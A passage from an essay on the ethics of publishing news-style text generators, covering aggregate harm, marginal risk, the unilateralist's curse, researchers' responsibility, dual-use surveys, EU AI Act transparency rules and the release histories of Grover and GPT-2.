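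For such a team, Glover's points about side effects are more useful. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have done. A refusal on principle can also influence colleagues a little, while accepting makes the work more respectable. Similarly, a team that holds back a tool has time for other work and makes it easier for the next team to hold back too. Glover admits that such effects can be too small to settle the matter, for example if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has little hope of another job.

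Some researchers say instead that their method adds very little to what already exists. Glover's story about bandits is a good reply. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each steals one villager's lunch. They then have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers lose their lunch again, although no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone.

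Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still counts as its fraction of the total harm. Kagan (2011) describes the general pattern, in which the results are bad if enough people act but no single act seems to matter. If each of 20 papers made forgers 2 per cent more productive, the combined increase would be about 49 per cent, but a study of any one paper would probably detect no effect.

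### People can misuse any tool

The PPLM researchers called the possibility of misuse inherent to general-purpose technologies. But people can misuse kitchen knives, word processors and nerve agents, so this does not help decide which ones to publish instructions for. That decision depends on how many misuses a tool makes possible, how much harm each does beyond what the user could have done without it, and what the tool is mainly for. A text generator can write thousands of false articles in a night, while a knife harms one person at a time and someone using a word processor still has to write each article. Pan and colleagues built BART-FG to replace facts in real articles with false ones, which is much closer to forgery than keeping a story on its subject.

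Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found that the added risk from models with open weights differs greatly between kinds of misuse. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make pictures of a particular person and good defences were hard to find. Models have since become much better at finding software flaws, so the low estimate may be out of date.

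### Whether defenders can use the knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe set out when the argument for publishing software flaws also applies to other research. Publication helps attackers if they would otherwise lack the knowledge and are able to use it. It helps defenders if a good defence exists, the knowledge leads them to it, and they can put it in place at a reasonable cost.

Software meets these conditions well. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and no simple countermeasure was completely effective short of replacing the system. Knowledge about nuclear weapons hardly helps defenders, since a centrifuge blueprint is no use to someone building a bunker.

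Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse is harder to fix than software flaws because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used a generated voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. No update can remove this habit, and few people would want to lose it. Readers' trust in well-written news is a similar habit. Warning everyone to be suspicious may also lead people to doubt true reports.

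A published detector can also help attackers, who can run generated articles through it and keep only those that pass. When Grover's makers filtered its articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Some detectors would also be impractical. To find generated voices on the telephone, a company might have to monitor ordinary calls, and it would wrongly flag some. If the defenders are large platforms such as Facebook, their own AI researchers could probably have discovered the method without the paper.

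Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They do not weigh other benefits, such as scientific progress.

A newsletter editor could learn from the Collocation2Text paper on guide phrases that a false report of a footbridge collapse may be fluently written. But the editor could learn this from a one-sentence warning, and would still have to go and check the footbridge. Publishing measurements of existing models, as Vykopal and colleagues did with ChatGPT's refusals, helps defenders more than publishing guide-phrase methods.

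### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues offer a more careful way to estimate harm. They use six steps to assess the marginal harm of open models, which they call marginal risk. The right-hand column applies these steps to a guide-phrase method for Russian in June 2022.

| Step | Question | Guide-phrase method |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse it, and how? | A small operation that wants false local news |
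| Existing risk | What can they do already? | Write articles, hire writers or copy other sites |
| Existing defences | What stops them now? | Moderation of fake accounts, fact-checkers, local knowledge |
| Marginal risk | What does the release add? | Cheaper text on a chosen claim, with no measured effect on readers |
| New defences | Can defenders adapt? | Partly, since detectors can train on samples but people must still check facts |
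| Uncertainty | What does the estimate assume? | That writing was not the operation's main difficulty |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in six of them. One of the seven, by Musser, concerned disinformation and showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues judged that it gave no evidence that such propaganda works on real audiences or that open models help it get past existing defences. Musser also left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining accounts and avoiding moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger than the cost of writing.

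If they are right, cheap text changes little. Suppose an operation spends a tenth of its budget on writing and the rest on reaching people. Even if text became free, the operation could do only about 11 per cent more for the same money. That fits the operations OpenAI described in 2026, which found readers much harder to get than text.

A gap in the evidence doesn't prove that the risk is low, though, and Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. They also say that their framework is not enough to decide on a release, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, consider what is lost by not releasing a model, or account for unforeseen dangers. If researchers compare each new method only with the one before it, every step will look harmless, even if the total increase in risk is large.

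### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning researchers can still publish too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the value of the step with some error. If the true value is negative, one member who overestimates it by enough will go ahead, whatever the others think. For $N$ members and a true value $V^*$, the probability that this happens is

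$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that a member's error is below $x$. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1. One team working alone would publish by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With four teams the probability that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. If each team also overrated its own work by half a standard deviation, the probability with four teams would rise to 77 per cent.

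Bostrom and colleagues named the effect after the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's highest bidder to have overestimated the item's value. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who released some in 1859 and thought that a few could do little harm.

The unilateralist's curse weakens the argument that others would publish anyway. If ten teams could publish a method, one of them probably will, even if the method is harmful and most of the teams know it. So the likelihood that someone will publish is not evidence that publishing is wise.

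As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote, or at least consider how a vote would go. They could also demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In a version of the model where true values are normally distributed around zero, it is best for a team to act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two teams, or above 1 when there are four. A team that thinks the benefits only just outweigh the harm should therefore not publish. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that people who allow for the curse can avoid much of the damage.

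Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Another online essay is titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that a vote could include the public. They add that acting alone may have been valuable when scholars deferred too much to authority, but that scientists now win prizes for being original and first.

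The objection that opponents of publication may be protecting their own secrets seems weaker for a text generator than for a leak. Ellsberg's colleagues worked for the government whose secrets the Pentagon Papers contained, but most people who doubt that a tool for steering news should be released have nothing to hide.

### Who gains, who is harmed and what cannot be undone

Adding up the benefits and harms of a release does not show who receives them. The researchers gain a publication and other teams a method to build on, while the harm falls on readers of false articles and on the people named in them. Nobody asks these people for consent. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a vote on such a step could include everyone it affects, not only those able to take it.

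Secrecy also harms people who have no say in it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that less openness could exclude people from research and concentrate control of AI in a few wealthy groups and nations. Speakers of languages that the large laboratories neglect would be among the first to lose out.

Uncertainty about harm matters because nobody can withdraw a tool after its release. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can stop offering a model's weights but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can keep sharing against the developer's wishes. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* makes the same point about weapons. A designer may have an excellent reason to create a weapon, such as stopping an aggressor about to destroy her country, but the design will still exist after that reason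 is gone.

Suppose the 60 units of harm from full release in the invented example are an average, with a 90 per cent chance of 20 units and a 10 per cent chance of 420. A team that considers only the most likely outcome would expect full release to be worth 80 units, although on average it is worth 40.

The team could publish the paper first and release the tool only if the harm turns out to be low. This is worth up to $70 + 0.9 \times 10 = 79$, since in nine cases out of ten the team gains the tool's 10 units of benefit without the extra harm. But waiting helps only if someone learns about the harm in the meantime, and people who misuse such a method on their own computers leave few traces.

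### The case for publishing

The best argument for publishing a new guide-phrase method in 2026 is that it can do little harm. Tailoring messages to their readers made them little or no more persuasive in the largest experiments, and generating text was already almost free in 2023. Someone whose chatbot refuses a request can download an open model that follows instructions, but must still find readers, which is harder. If the method adds 2 units of harm and 5 of benefit, full release is the best option.

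Secrecy also hinders science. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments on them. Safety filters can also rule out some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusive behaviour. Few researchers could train a replacement, since the computing for the Llama 2 models would have cost about 6 million dollars at early 2024 prices. With open models, researchers have studied watermarks for generated text and found attacks that also work on closed models.

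Publishing the paper without the tool avoids only part of this loss. Re-tests of steering methods like Lorandi and Belz's are much harder from written descriptions alone. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

This argument for publishing Collocation2Text is good in 2026 but was weaker in June 2022, when nobody measured how many would-be deceivers lacked another way to produce text. It also depends on text being the cheap part of an influence operation. A method that ran thousands of convincing accounts, or learned from readers' reactions which version of a false story each would pass on, would help with the expensive part, and its inventors could not point to a cheap substitute.

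## What responsibility the authors bear

Suppose a team publishes a guide-phrase method, and a year later someone uses it to write a false report that a village footbridge has collapsed. Walkers stay away, and the café on the far bank loses a week's trade. The person who wrote the report is to blame for the lie. It is less clear whether the researchers share that blame, which is a separate question from whether they took enough care before publishing.

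Whether a team took enough care depends on what it knew and did when it published. A team that never thought about misuse was careless even if nobody misuses its method, just as a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing is careless. A team that considered misuse and took sensible precautions before publishing did its duty, even if a forger later uses the method. People who defend publication by citing positive applications often conclude that deceivers bear the blame, but that does not settle whether the team took enough care.

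### Contribution, foreseeability, control and alternatives

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about the details, but they usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person contributed to it, could have foreseen it, had some control over it and had a reasonable alternative.

The researchers contributed to the footbridge report, since the forger used their method to help write it. How much difference they made depends on when the forger wrote it, since a forger in 2026 could have asked a chatbot instead. The researchers contributed nothing to most false articles.

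Foreseeability is the easiest condition to settle. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) distinguishes misuse that is easy to foresee, misuse that researchers could have foreseen but missed, and misuse that nobody could have foreseen. Guide-phrase methods belong in the first group, because the K2T researchers named misinformation in their ethics statement. Researchers surveyed for *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) saw the danger too. They rated how vulnerable their tasks were to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5, and text generation averaged 3.8, compared with 2.7 for searching and mining text.

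Researchers can foresee kinds of misuse but not particular lies, and that is enough to create a duty of care. A builder who leaves a hole in the pavement is responsible for injuries even though he does not know who will fall in. Researchers are also responsible for misuse they should have foreseen, because otherwise a team could escape responsibility by never thinking about the subject.

OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT user, but a team that publishes a downloadable text generator can neither ban its users nor recall copies. The team's responsibility therefore rests almost entirely on choices it makes before release, which is a reason for it to take more care at that stage than a company that can correct its mistakes later.

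An alternative is reasonable only if the team could have chosen it without too great a sacrifice. Giving up the paper might prevent a doctoral student from getting a degree, but other choices require much less. Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov tested Collocation2Text on news articles, although short stories would have been just as good a test of fluency and of the path between phrases. A team that uses news could check some of the generated claims and report how many were false. It could also withhold part of the work. Hagendorff gives the example of Pluribus, a poker program that beats professional players. Its inventors published only an outline of the code to avoid harming poker players and online poker companies.

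The four conditions therefore support a duty of care for anyone who publishes a guide-phrase method. They support blaming that person for a false article only if someone used the method to produce it, and then usually only in small part.

### The liar's free choice

A person who uses a published text generator to lie could have chosen to tell the truth. This makes the generator's inventor different from an engineer whose badly designed bridge collapses without anyone else's help. Similarly, in English law, a third person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation between someone's mistake and a harm.

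The principle has an important exception. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out to fetch wallpaper, and a thief walked in and took jewellery. Although the thief had acted freely, the court held the decorator liable because the risk of thieves was the reason for locking the door.

Researchers owe newspaper readers less than the decorator owed the homeowner. The decorator had a contract, and locking the door would have harmed nobody, whereas holding back a useful tool deprives honest users of it. But the reasoning in the decorator's case still applies to precautions against deceivers. A team that could easily have taken such a precaution cannot excuse its failure to do so by saying that the deceiver acted freely, because every deceiver does.

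Deception is also predictable across a large group of users, even though each user decides freely. Hagendorff takes as a basic premise that some people will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible. If one in a thousand people who download a tool would use it to deceive, about five of every 5,000 will do so.

Kaffee and colleagues discuss a 2009 paper on forbidding science by Marchant and Pope, who argue that the law should forbid the misuse of research and leave the research itself alone. In their view, nobody can enforce a ban on a line of research across the world, laws on science go out of date quickly, and interest groups may abuse them. It is also hard to tell in advance which discoveries will have harmful uses.

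This is a sound rule when the authorities can find the deceiver. The operators in OpenAI's reports, who were often in another country, hid behind invented journalists and a fictitious research director. Researchers are no guiltier when the culprit is out of reach, and it would be unfair to punish them for being easier to find. But when punishment is unlikely, precautions taken before publication have to prevent more of the harm.

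### Many contributors to one false report

A report steered with Collocation2Text depends on many people. Zmitrovich and colleagues made ruGPT-3 and ruRoBERTa, and Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov combined them. Someone else may have built a convenient program around the method, a company hosts the website, and neighbours forward the report. Each can truthfully say that it would not exist, or would not have spread, without the others.

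In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that responsibility for computer systems becomes unclear because so many people build them (discussed in Leins, Lau and Baldwin, *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, 2020). She also pointed out that errors are inevitable, people like to blame the computer, and developers dislike answering for the tools they make. Text generators make each of these problems worse. If a steered report names an innocent engineer as the cause of the collapse, the user can say that the model invented the name, and the model's makers can say that the user asked for a report of a collapse.

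Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, as when two people push a car off a cliff together. If blame were instead a fixed amount divided among contributors, a forger could become less guilty by using more software, which is absurd. The researchers can therefore bear some responsibility without reducing the forger's, and the forger's guilt is no reason to excuse the researchers entirely.

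Small contributions are harder to assess. Hagendorff distinguishes single inventions that are dangerous on their own from long series of small inventions that gradually become dangerous together. Steering methods are clearly such a series. Glover's example of bandits who each take one bean from every bowl shows why a tiny share of a large harm still counts. But no single team can answer for the whole series, so the conferences, universities and funders that deal with all the teams must bear part of the responsibility.

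### Definitions of dual use

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by dual use. According to van Miltenburg's *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit introduced the term to language processing in an influential 2016 article. They followed the philosopher Hans Jonas and applied it to the unintended consequences of research that harm people's lives. In their view, researchers "may not directly be held responsible" for such consequences, but can still acknowledge that their work enables questionable practices, make others aware of this and lead an informed discussion.

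Kaffee and colleagues objected that this definition leaves out malicious reuse. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research products developed without harmful intent. Their definition excludes unintended side effects, such as a translation program reproducing gender stereotypes, and projects whose main purpose is harmful from the start.

If a villager posts a chatbot's mistaken report about the footbridge in good faith, that is a dual-use problem under Hovy and Spruit's definition but not under Kaffee's. If a forger steers the model into reporting a collapse, it is a dual-use problem under both, since the inventors did not intend the forgery. Hovy and Spruit's broader definition suits generated news better in one respect, because much false text comes from honest users and model errors, but Kaffee's narrower one makes it easier to say what a researcher should guard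 against.

The duties differ as well. Hovy and Spruit ask for acknowledgement and leadership, which a careful ethics statement could provide. Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist of eight questions. Five concern possible uses: whether the researchers have stated the intended use, and whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress people, or to manipulate them, for example with disinformation. The other three concern prevention: whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them in the subject, and whether its ethics board approved the work.

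For Collocation2Text, the answer to the disinformation question would be yes, as it would for almost any text generator. The checklist has no question about how large the danger is or what to do about it, so nothing follows from that answer. Kaffee and colleagues took encouragement from medicine, where simple checklists reduce errors. But items on a surgical checklist, such as counting the swabs, are tasks a team can complete, unlike the question "could this spread disinformation". Kaffee and colleagues describe checklists as a starting point, and mention the criticism that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who make the software.

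### Dangerous biology and forbidden knowledge

Some ethicists think that researchers on text generation should learn from biology, which has dealt with dual use for much longer. In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to control pests altered the mousepox virus to make mice infertile. The new strain killed the mice instead, including vaccinated ones, and other scientists feared that terrorists could use the same technique on smallpox. The team had not foreseen this danger when it began, but it was clear by the time the results were ready to publish. The duty to think about misuse therefore continues after a project is approved.

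Leins and colleagues describe a later case. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets, which suggested that it might also pass between people. The Dutch government objected to publication and made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which it later granted. The dispute led several countries to adopt new policies.

In biology, scientists share responsibility with funders, universities, journals and governments, which can act at different stages. Funders can refuse to fund a project, journals can question its publication, and health services can vaccinate people in case someone misuses the results. For generated news, the equivalent of vaccination is a public that checks surprising reports and a local paper that can send someone to check them in person.

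A steered news article cannot kill millions of people, so rules designed for smallpox would be far too strict for it. Leins and colleagues concede that algorithms are unlikely to be fatal, but think the risk of social disruption grows as language models become more powerful.

Hagendorff asks which knowledge researchers should withhold. He rates a discovery by how much harm it could do, how soon, how easily people can obtain it, how much skill misuse takes, and how visible the danger is. By these measures a guide-phrase method is a mixed case. Someone could misuse it at once, and the danger is plain, but the user needs some programming skill and a single false local report does limited damage.

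Hagendorff does not want to restrict basic research in machine learning, which has countless uses. He would consider limits only on specific applied work, and calls even those problematic because they restrict scientific freedom. He answers the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway by citing studies in which both good and bad conduct spread by imitation. These studies give some support to Glover's hope that a researcher's refusal influences colleagues.

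### What researchers say

Kaffee and colleagues ran their survey from April to June 2022, so it was open when Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov presented Collocation2Text. Of the 256 people who started the survey, 48 finished. Most of the 48 worked at universities, and almost all lived in Europe or North America.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Dual use is somewhat or very important to their research | 77% |
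| They think about it often or always | 46% |
| They take no steps to prevent misuse | 31.8% |
| They choose tasks that seem hard to misuse | 22.7% |
| They feel positive about their institution's support | 37.5% |

With 48 respondents, the figures are rough. Even a random sample of that size would leave the true value behind the 46 per cent somewhere between about 32 and 60 per cent. This sample was not random, and people interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so researchers as a whole may worry less about misuse and do less about it. One respondent who disliked the whole subject wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Another 2022 survey, on the general views of language-processing researchers, found that 59 per cent considered it unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse.

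Kaffee and colleagues found that their survey respondents mostly thought about misuse when choosing a project and writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. They point out that the dangers are often clearer once the product exists. Inventors can do only so much after publishing a downloadable tool, but they could still watch for misuse and warn others.

Van Miltenburg's survey covered only text generation. The board of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main learned society for language processing, had asked each of its special interest groups about dual use. In October 2024 van Miltenburg, who then chaired the group on text generation, wrote to its mailing list of between 400 and 500 people. He received 23 answers and published the results in January 2025.

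The respondents knew the dangers well, and mentioned large-scale misinformation, persuasive text that leads people to harmful behaviour, and fraudulent messages tailored to their victims. But only seven named research topics that they thought might be ethically or legally out of bounds, such as persuasive text for manipulation, imitation of real people and military uses. Van Miltenburg comments that there can be good reasons to study all of these, if researchers handle them carefully.

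Two respondents saw no point in the survey. One called the question about negative effects "ridiculous" and compared text generation to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink, arguing that a creative person can do harm with any of them. Van Miltenburg agreed that people can use anything for bad ends, but replied that academics hold a privileged position because society pays them to gain knowledge and share it. He said they should therefore ask what kind of society they want and how their work affects it.

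His reply explains why academics should consider the public, but not why text generators need more consideration than hammers. A better answer is that people have known for thousands of years what a hammer can do, while the effects of a new method may be clear only to its inventors. It is also easier to tell who used a hammer than who used a text generator.

Another respondent wrote that nobody has to use AI. Van Miltenburg answered that almost all the harms on his list come from other people's use of it. For example, the café owner who lost a week's trade may never have used a chatbot.

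### Small groups and large companies

If every team had to study the social effects of its methods, the burden would be heaviest for the teams with the fewest resources. Two researchers developed Collocation2Text, while the organisation behind ruGPT-3 had the computing power to pre-train large models. Yet the larger organisation's model generates most of the text, and in 2026 most people who want generated text use a company's chatbot.

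The available examples of good conduct come from rich organisations. OpenAI spent nine months studying possible misuse of GPT-2 with outside partners while releasing it, and Leins and colleagues note that few other institutions could do the same. Kaffee's checklist includes a question about approval by an ethics board, but such boards mainly protect participants in experiments and rarely review effects on society. One of van Miltenburg's respondents pointed out that some researchers in industry have no board. Van Miltenburg acknowledges that, as a full-time academic, he has time to think about these matters.

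This is a reason to make the duty proportionate to an organisation's resources and its share in the harm, rather than to drop it. A small team can spend an afternoon considering who might misuse its method, choose its examples accordingly and report what it found. A company with millions of users can fairly be expected to do much more, including monitoring what people do with its model.

Institutions can also take over some of the work. Bernstein and colleagues tested a review board that considered a project's effects on society when researchers applied for funding. According to Kaffee and colleagues, the review influenced the proposals. Such a review would give a small team help from specialists while it could still easily change its plans.

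Leins and colleagues doubt that the ACL should be an ethical gatekeeper or has the resources to be one. They suggest that everyone who releases code or models with a paper at an ACL conference might provide a structured risk assessment and, where there is a risk, a plan to manage it. Such a requirement would at least apply to large and small contributors alike, but not to companies that never submit their models.

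### Professional codes

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for language-processing researchers, has adopted the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Under this code, professionals should avoid harm, make the public good their central concern, and consider whether people will use their work "in socially responsible ways".

From 2020, the EMNLP organisers required papers to comply with the code and reserved the right to reject those that did not, including papers that did not address legitimate ethical concerns. Leins and colleagues welcomed this as a first step but pointed out that the code is deliberately abstract. It gives little help to a reviewer who has to decide whether a paper on steered news "avoids harm".

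In 2018 McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM's code of ethics affects decisions. They gave two groups of technology professionals a series of ethical problems that arise at work, and showed the code to one group first. The groups' answers did not differ significantly on any problem. Written exercises may miss some effects, and a code can still give reviewers grounds for rejecting a paper. But the experiment gives little reason to think that adopting a code changes what researchers do.

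### European law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that bears directly on generated text, and it requires very little of researchers. It does not cover research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, nor systems and models made solely for scientific research. Its preamble, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives respect for the freedom of science as the reason. A paper that describes a method is not an AI system, so Collocation2Text would have created no duties under the Act even if it had been written in Paris.

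It is less certain whether the Act covers a released program. The Act generally exempts systems under free and open-source licences, but not those with transparency duties under Article 50, which include text generators. Their providers must put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Someone who charges nothing can still be a provider, but only if they supply the system as part of a commercial activity or put it into service. A university team that only posts its research code may well fall outside this definition. Even if the team added a mark, a user could delete that step from the code.

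These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

People who use a generator in their work have a separate duty to disclose that text is artificial if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. *Transparency obligations*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out an exception for text that a person has reviewed or an editor has controlled, provided that someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are meant to help authorities and companies apply these rules consistently.

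The rules lead to some odd results for reports about the footbridge.

| Generated report | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| A council publishes a true report that nobody has checked | Yes |
| A newspaper publishes a false report that an editor reviewed and takes responsibility for | No |
| A villager posts a false report from a private account | Probably not, since the duty does not cover personal use |
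| A propaganda site publishes a false report that nobody has checked | Yes, though its operators are unlikely to comply |

The label tells readers how someone produced a text, not whether it is true. The exception for reviewed text makes sense for honest newspapers, because an editor who takes responsibility can be sued or shamed. It does little to stop deceivers, who carefully review the falsehoods they want to publish. The newspaper in the table has not broken the labelling rule, though it may have broken other laws, such as those on defamation.

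The July amendment shows that European lawmakers can impose a much stronger duty on the makers of a generator. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or supply systems that readily produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, unless they have reasonable safeguards. The duty covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, so a user's free choice does not excuse a provider who took no precautions, for the same reason that the decorator was liable for the theft.

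No such rule covers false news. Lawmakers defended the restriction on images partly by arguing that it is narrow, whereas a ban on generators that foreseeably produce false text would cover almost every language model. The safeguards would also be much harder to build. A filter can often detect a sexual image from the image alone, but detecting a false report of a bridge collapse requires information about the bridge.

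## Ways of releasing a method, and what each prevents

European law largely leaves researchers to decide how much of a text generator to publish. They can release some of the paper, the program code, the data and the model's trained parameters, and withhold the rest. Researchers who built generators of news-style text have tried most of the combinations.

### Releasing everything

Zhang, Gu and Plummer (2021), in *Show, Write, and Retrieve*, publicly released the program for their news generator, ENGINE. Given details such as a headline, a date and a photograph, ENGINE works out which people, places and organisations the photograph is likely to show and writes an article that mentions them. Zhang and colleagues accept that people could use it for misinformation, but argue that detectors built for GPT-2 also work on ENGINE because it has the same internal structure. In their test, OpenAI's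 detector judged 84 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 67.6 per cent for human readers. However, they also suggest that their technique might fool such detectors if someone used it in a generator with a different structure, which anyone who has the program can try.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) makes a bolder claim, that its generator, Grover, is the best protection against generated news. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. They split each article into its website, date, authors, headline and body, so that Grover learned to produce any of these parts from the others. A user who supplies a website and a headline gets an article in that site's style. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest GPT-2, and cost about 25,000 dollars to train.

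Zellers and colleagues had Grover rewrite articles from propaganda sites, then asked crowd workers to rate the trustworthiness of the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 3. The originals averaged 2.19 and the rewrites 2.42. Workers judged whether each article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result has more to do with style than with whether they believed the article. Grover's versions of ordinary news scored lower than the journalists' articles.

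To turn Grover into a detector, the researchers added a small layer that labels an article as human-written or machine-written, and trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind. The table gives the percentage of articles each detector labelled correctly, where random guessing would get about 50% right.

| Detector | Parameters | Articles by the largest Grover | By the middle one | By the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
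| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" compares Grover's 92 per cent accuracy at detecting its own fake news with 73 per cent for the best existing detectors, and concludes in its abstract that researchers should release strong generators. Part of that gap comes from size, since the largest Grover detector was more than four times as large as its rivals. Among detectors of similar size, Grover beat GPT-2 by about 9 points.

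Evidence against the claim that defenders need the generator to detect its text appeared within months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) built a detector from RoBERTa, a model designed to fill gaps in a text, not to write. It recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy, and consistently did better than a detector made from a GPT-2 of the same capacity. Defenders could therefore detect generated text with a model that cannot write news well. In a 2023 test by Vykopal and colleagues, Grover's detector did little better than guessing on text from newer models.

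The published summary of the NeurIPS (2019) reviews called the work on Grover important and timely but warned that it risked confusing "fake text", which a computer wrote, with "fake news", which is untrue. The researchers wrote on the project's web page, *Grover* (2019), that Grover was "not a panacea" and might do worse in practice than in their experiments.

Their argument that defenders benefit from examples of generated news, even imperfect ones, has held up better. When the detector had only 16 to 256 articles from the forger's own model, adding articles from a weaker generator raised its accuracy from around 50 per cent to about 78. But a team can publish examples without publishing the model that wrote them.

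Zellers and colleagues shared the models with researchers before making them public. Nobody can now take them back.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI said it held back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It staggered the releases to give researchers time to study each version before the next appeared.

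Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI used the time to watch websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It divided possible misusers into three groups: people with little skill, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. It found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. It could not see much of what states were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

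Four outside groups studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2 under legal agreements or through an interface that let them generate text without having the model. Researchers at Cornell found that readers considered the best articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75 per cent, similar to real articles from *The New York Times*. Some readers noticed errors and still found the story plausible. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that training GPT-2 further on extremist writing made its output much harder for Grover to detect.

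The release plan depended on nobody else building the same model, but two groups of students did. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to Solaiman and colleagues, he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their version, and argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a release works only if the model is difficult to replicate. Leahy's decision therefore delayed public access to the model by weeks at most.

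The Brown students also built a public substitute for the training data that OpenAI had not released. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the substitute almost 500,000 times a month. OpenAI's caution inconvenienced some researchers enough that they spent months working around it.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's report, later made a different criticism. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *3rd June 2024*, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

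It is hard to say how much misuse the staged release prevented. OpenAI found almost none while only the smaller versions were public, which might mean that the delay was unnecessary or that these versions were too weak to be useful. The delay produced a good detector, a public collection of GPT-2's output and some evidence about readers. From August, though, anyone could use Brown's model, which was the same size as the largest GPT-2.

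Replication has also become much cheaper. *28th May 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes a program that trains the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

### Keeping back the trained parameters

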